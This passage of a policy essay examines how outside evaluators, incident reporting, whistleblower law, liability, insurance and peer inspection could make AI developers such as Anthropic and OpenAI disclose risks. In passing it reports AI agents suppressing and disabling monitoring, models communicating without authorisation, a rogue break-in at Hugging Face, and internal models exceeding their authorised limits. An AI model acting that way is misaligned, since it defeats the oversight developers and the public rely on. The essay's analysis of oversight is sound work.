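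METR also published an updated review, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for automated research to "low", expressed less confidence in that rating, and estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. These changes addressed METR's criticism, but the models had also improved, so the changes can't be attributed to METR alone.

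METR then reviewed the new version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In 2025 METR commented before Anthropic had publicly committed to a position, which is when accountability tends to help most. Early comments probably produce a better report, but outsiders then see less of the company's first attempt, and so learn less about how well it judges risk when nobody is correcting it.

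### Who chooses, pays and informs the reviewer

Anthropic invited METR to do this work, and METR depended on Anthropic for most of the facts. During the 2025 review, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its questions. Anthropic advertised for volunteers internally, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR also couldn't directly check the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

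Other industries have had trouble with this kind of dependence. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. Nobody explained the key differences between the two versions to the pilots. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the reviewer comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided the factories into two groups. One group chose and paid its auditors as usual. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements.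 Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were far less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The new auditors' work was also checked, and they later earned bonuses for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid them. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI system has hidden goals. But the experiment is a warning about AI reviews, because developers still choose the reviewers and nobody repeats a sample of the reviews.

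Payment arrangements for outside AI evaluators vary. METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment in autumn 2026, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

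Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In an open letter, a group of evaluators proposed a stricter rule that would exclude anyone with other significant business with the developer. Accenture is large enough that it might meet Anthropic's standard but not the one in the letter.

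### Evidence the public can't see

In autumn, METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, conducting about fifteen staff interviews and studying internal data. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

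Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which had inside access, got 1.9 by the same measure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the result surprised METR's own team, which hadn't expected much acceleration. It quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's policy uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and METR used a later period.

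Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The 2025 redactions had been small, and METR had judged them reasonable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the 2026 redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and help others go faster.

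McCandlish's second reason is serious if fast progress is dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell how much each reason mattered, and they can revise their own estimates only as far as they trust METR.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise for his. Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such testing was too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

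Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, though its own arrangement is voluntary and a bank can't send its inspectors away.

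These terms are better than those METR accepted in 2025, when Anthropic could review METR's text before publication (though Anthropic made no changes). The heavily redacted assessment doesn't show how the new terms work because, according to McCandlish, that project began earlier and was separate.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November. The limits in the table come from documents from OpenAI and the evaluators, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

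| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |

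Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

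Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether awkward facts are published. Apollo has the right to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to confirm things that are true.

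### How aviation separates learning from blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early towards Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. The programme has received more than two million reports.

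A pilot who reports also gets some protection. If she broke a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but generally won't fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and she loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. Under a similar programme, an airline can avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it and then fixes the cause.

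The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious aviation accidents. It is independent of the FAA, can't punish anyone, and may criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Victims can still sue, but federal law bars them from using the board's accident report as evidence in a claim for damages, so the board can state a probable cause without deciding who should pay. Victims can usually use the investigators' factual findings. The FAA can decline to follow the board's recommendations.

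Pilots choose whether to file confidential reports, so the reports are much more useful for discovering an unknown path to an accident than for estimating how often it occurs. They therefore mainly improve the structure of a risk model.

### What AI developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

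The definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that the definition doesn't cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

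In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten days for deaths. Officials learn of harms sooner under both systems, but neither offers anything like the protection that pilots get for reporting their own mistakes.

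Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident also give it little incentive to look for incidents. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Amodei on 2 September that an intrusion in April had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. OpenAI had also missed a warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between models but nobody escalated it.

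On 10 August, Casar had asked Anthropic for logs and answers to a list of questions. He wrote that the company had withheld the logs and failed to answer most of the questions fully, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three intrusions it had disclosed were the only ones. Its first scan had missed another intrusion, from January. A member of Congress can draw attention to missing facts with a letter, but compelling a company to supply them usually takes a committee subpoena.

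California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a company's disclosures can be used against it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November over the Hugging Face break-in, asking a judge to change OpenAI's practices and take away the profits it made from them. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the company's report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its published research on how supervision gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI pointed to its published reports as proof that it was taking the problem seriously.

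Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and publishing some research later shouldn't protect a company from such a claim. But a lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. In aviation, a rule that keeps the safety board's report out of damages claims removes part of that concern.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

A reviewer who depends on a company for information learns more if employees can speak freely. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not give him details.

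OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

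Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't publish. Even so, the firings could make other employees more cautious, because someone who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired may avoid all such conversations. METR would then hear less from the people best placed to correct its mistakes.

California's AI law protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the protected recipients, so it offers little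 help to an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator such as METR.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which should give it a reason to estimate that harm correctly. The economist Steven Shavell explained in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) that this incentive is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $100 million, because it can't pay more than its assets. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save society $5 billion on average but save the firm only $50 million, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

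This also affects which evidence the firm cares about. If new tests show that the disaster would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the firm's expected payment stays at $0.1 billion. Like the fund manager's pay, the payment doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so the firm has a financial reason to revise its estimate of the probability but not of the severity.

The largest AI companies are now worth much more than $10 billion, but much of that value rests on hopes of future profit and would probably vanish after a catastrophe. Victims could collect only from what remained, because limited liability protects shareholders' other wealth. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no courts to award damages.

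### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this problem in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). Because a company can't pay after a catastrophe, courts would make it pay earlier, when it causes a smaller harm that reveals it was also risking a catastrophe. The court would award the victims compensation for their own losses and add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the company risked. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance.

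In the example above, the harm exceeds what the firm could pay by $990 billion. At a 1% chance, the expected unpaid harm is $9.9 billion. If the same carelessness is expected to cause ten small incidents, adding about $1 billion to the damages for each would make the firm pay for roughly the whole risk. A safeguard that halved both the chance of catastrophe and the number of incidents would then save the firm about $5 billion, so the firm would pay $1 billion for it.

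The proposal works only if small incidents are fairly common. If the firm had only a 20% chance of causing one before the catastrophe, the charge would have to be about $50 billion, five times what the firm owns. The small incidents must also have the same causes as the catastrophe, or the firm could prevent them without becoming much safer.

Proof is harder still, because a court would have to estimate the chance that a failure like this one leads to disaster. That figure is missing from every attempt to learn from AI near misses, and the two sides' expert witnesses could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. The charge might then depend more on which expert the jury believed than on what the company had done.

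US law also limits punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If an AI system did $5 million of damage, a $1 billion punitive award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 case in which the Court considered the harm a company's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. Applying that reasoning to human extinction would be a large step and probably need new legislation.

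Charging for near misses could also encourage companies to conceal them. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an incident and the charge is $1 billion either way, a company would pay $300 million on average if it hides the incident and $1 billion if it reports it. Weil's proposal might make companies more careful to avoid incidents but less willing to look for them.

### What insurers will cover

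An insurer that covers AI losses has its own money at stake when it estimates them, and unlike METR, it can refuse to cover a company that won't share information. A company that hides a known problem may lose its cover, which gives it a reason to tell the insurer, though the insurer may then raise the premium.

So far insurers have mostly covered small, measurable failures. Munich Re has insured AI suppliers against poor performance by their products since 2018, and Lloyd's of London insurers began covering some losses from chatbot errors in 2025. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already prepared an exclusion for some of its policies that applied to nearly any use of AI.

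The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03% of the harm in the version of Shavell's problem above. Insurers worry particularly that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can price that risk using catastrophe models and a long record of storms.

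An insurer may exclude AI risks from a policy simply because it can't price them, so an exclusion is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. An exclusion also means that nobody at the insurer has to develop a risk model. Compulsory insurance would force someone to estimate the risk, but if no insurer were willing to cover a catastrophe, the requirement would amount to a ban. Governments could avoid that by capping the cover or providing some of it themselves, but insurers would then have less reason to estimate the largest losses.

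### Nuclear operators as each other's inspectors

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators feared that another meltdown could shut down the whole industry. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees recounts INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect and grade each plant, usually about every two years. The heads of the companies hear each other's grades at a private meeting, and an insurer owned by the operators uses the grades to help set premiums. INPO also circulates lessons from mishaps, so a warning like the one from Davis-Besse should now reach every plant.

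Federal law also gives operators a direct financial reason to care how well other companies maintain their plants. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, and the maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. INPO was only partly responsible, because regulators had also become stricter and equipment had improved. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years without much effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would act. INPO told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon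 left.

INPO also missed some serious problems, such as the large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse. When workers discovered it in 2002, a thin steel lining was holding in the coolant. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes operators more willing to be frank but makes it hard for the public to judge the inspections.

AI companies also have some interest in each other's safety. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, and its spokesman complained that California had singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. But the nuclear operators mostly served separate regions and hardly competed, while an AI company can win customers when a rival has an accident. An AI developer might also refuse to let a competitor's engineers inspect its training methods. Requiring every developer to pay into a fund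 after any large AI accident would give them more reason to care about each other's safety, even without shared inspections.

### Rewarding a company for finding its own errors

Outside review, confidential reporting and liability affect a company's decision to disclose an error in different ways. A reviewer with access to internal records raises q, the chance that someone discovers a hidden error. Confidential reporting lowers D, the company's loss from admitting an error. Liability raises H, its loss when outsiders discover an error it hid, but also raises D unless courts treat companies that came forward more leniently.

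If liability multiplies both costs by ten, D and q × H both grow tenfold, so a company that was better off hiding an error still is. It may also become less willing to look for errors. Ordinary liability still gives the company a strong reason to prevent harm, but aviation's reporting system is much better at rewarding a company for finding its own errors. Outside review falls somewhere in between, and it rewards this more when the reviewer can say publicly what the company fixed.

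The US Environmental Protection Agency fines companies for violations but rewards them for looking for their own. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. A company that finds the violation another way can have that part reduced by 75% if it meets the other conditions. Neither reduction applies if the government was already about to discover the problem.

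Weil's charge could work similarly. Suppose the court takes 75% off the $1 billion charge for an incident that the company finds and reports promptly. Reporting the incident would then cost the company $0.25 billion, less than the $0.3 billion it expects to pay if it hides the incident. Victims would still get full compensation. But the company would pay only a quarter of the intended charge for the catastrophic risk, so it would spend too little on preventing a catastrophe.

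Courts could correct this by setting the full charge at $4 billion. Reporting an incident would still cost the company $1 billion, while hiding one would cost an expected $1.2 billion, given the 30% chance of discovery. If that chance fell to 20%, hiding the incident would be cheaper again, so the charge would work only if evaluators had enough access to find unreported incidents.

California's case against OpenAI is unlikely to create incentives of this kind. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Attorney General Bonta has called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If each counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. Orders to change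 its practices and give up profits could cost OpenAI far more. Unless the court gives credit for incidents that OpenAI found and disclosed itself, the case will give other developers a financial reason to avoid causing incidents, but no financial reason to be the first to find them.
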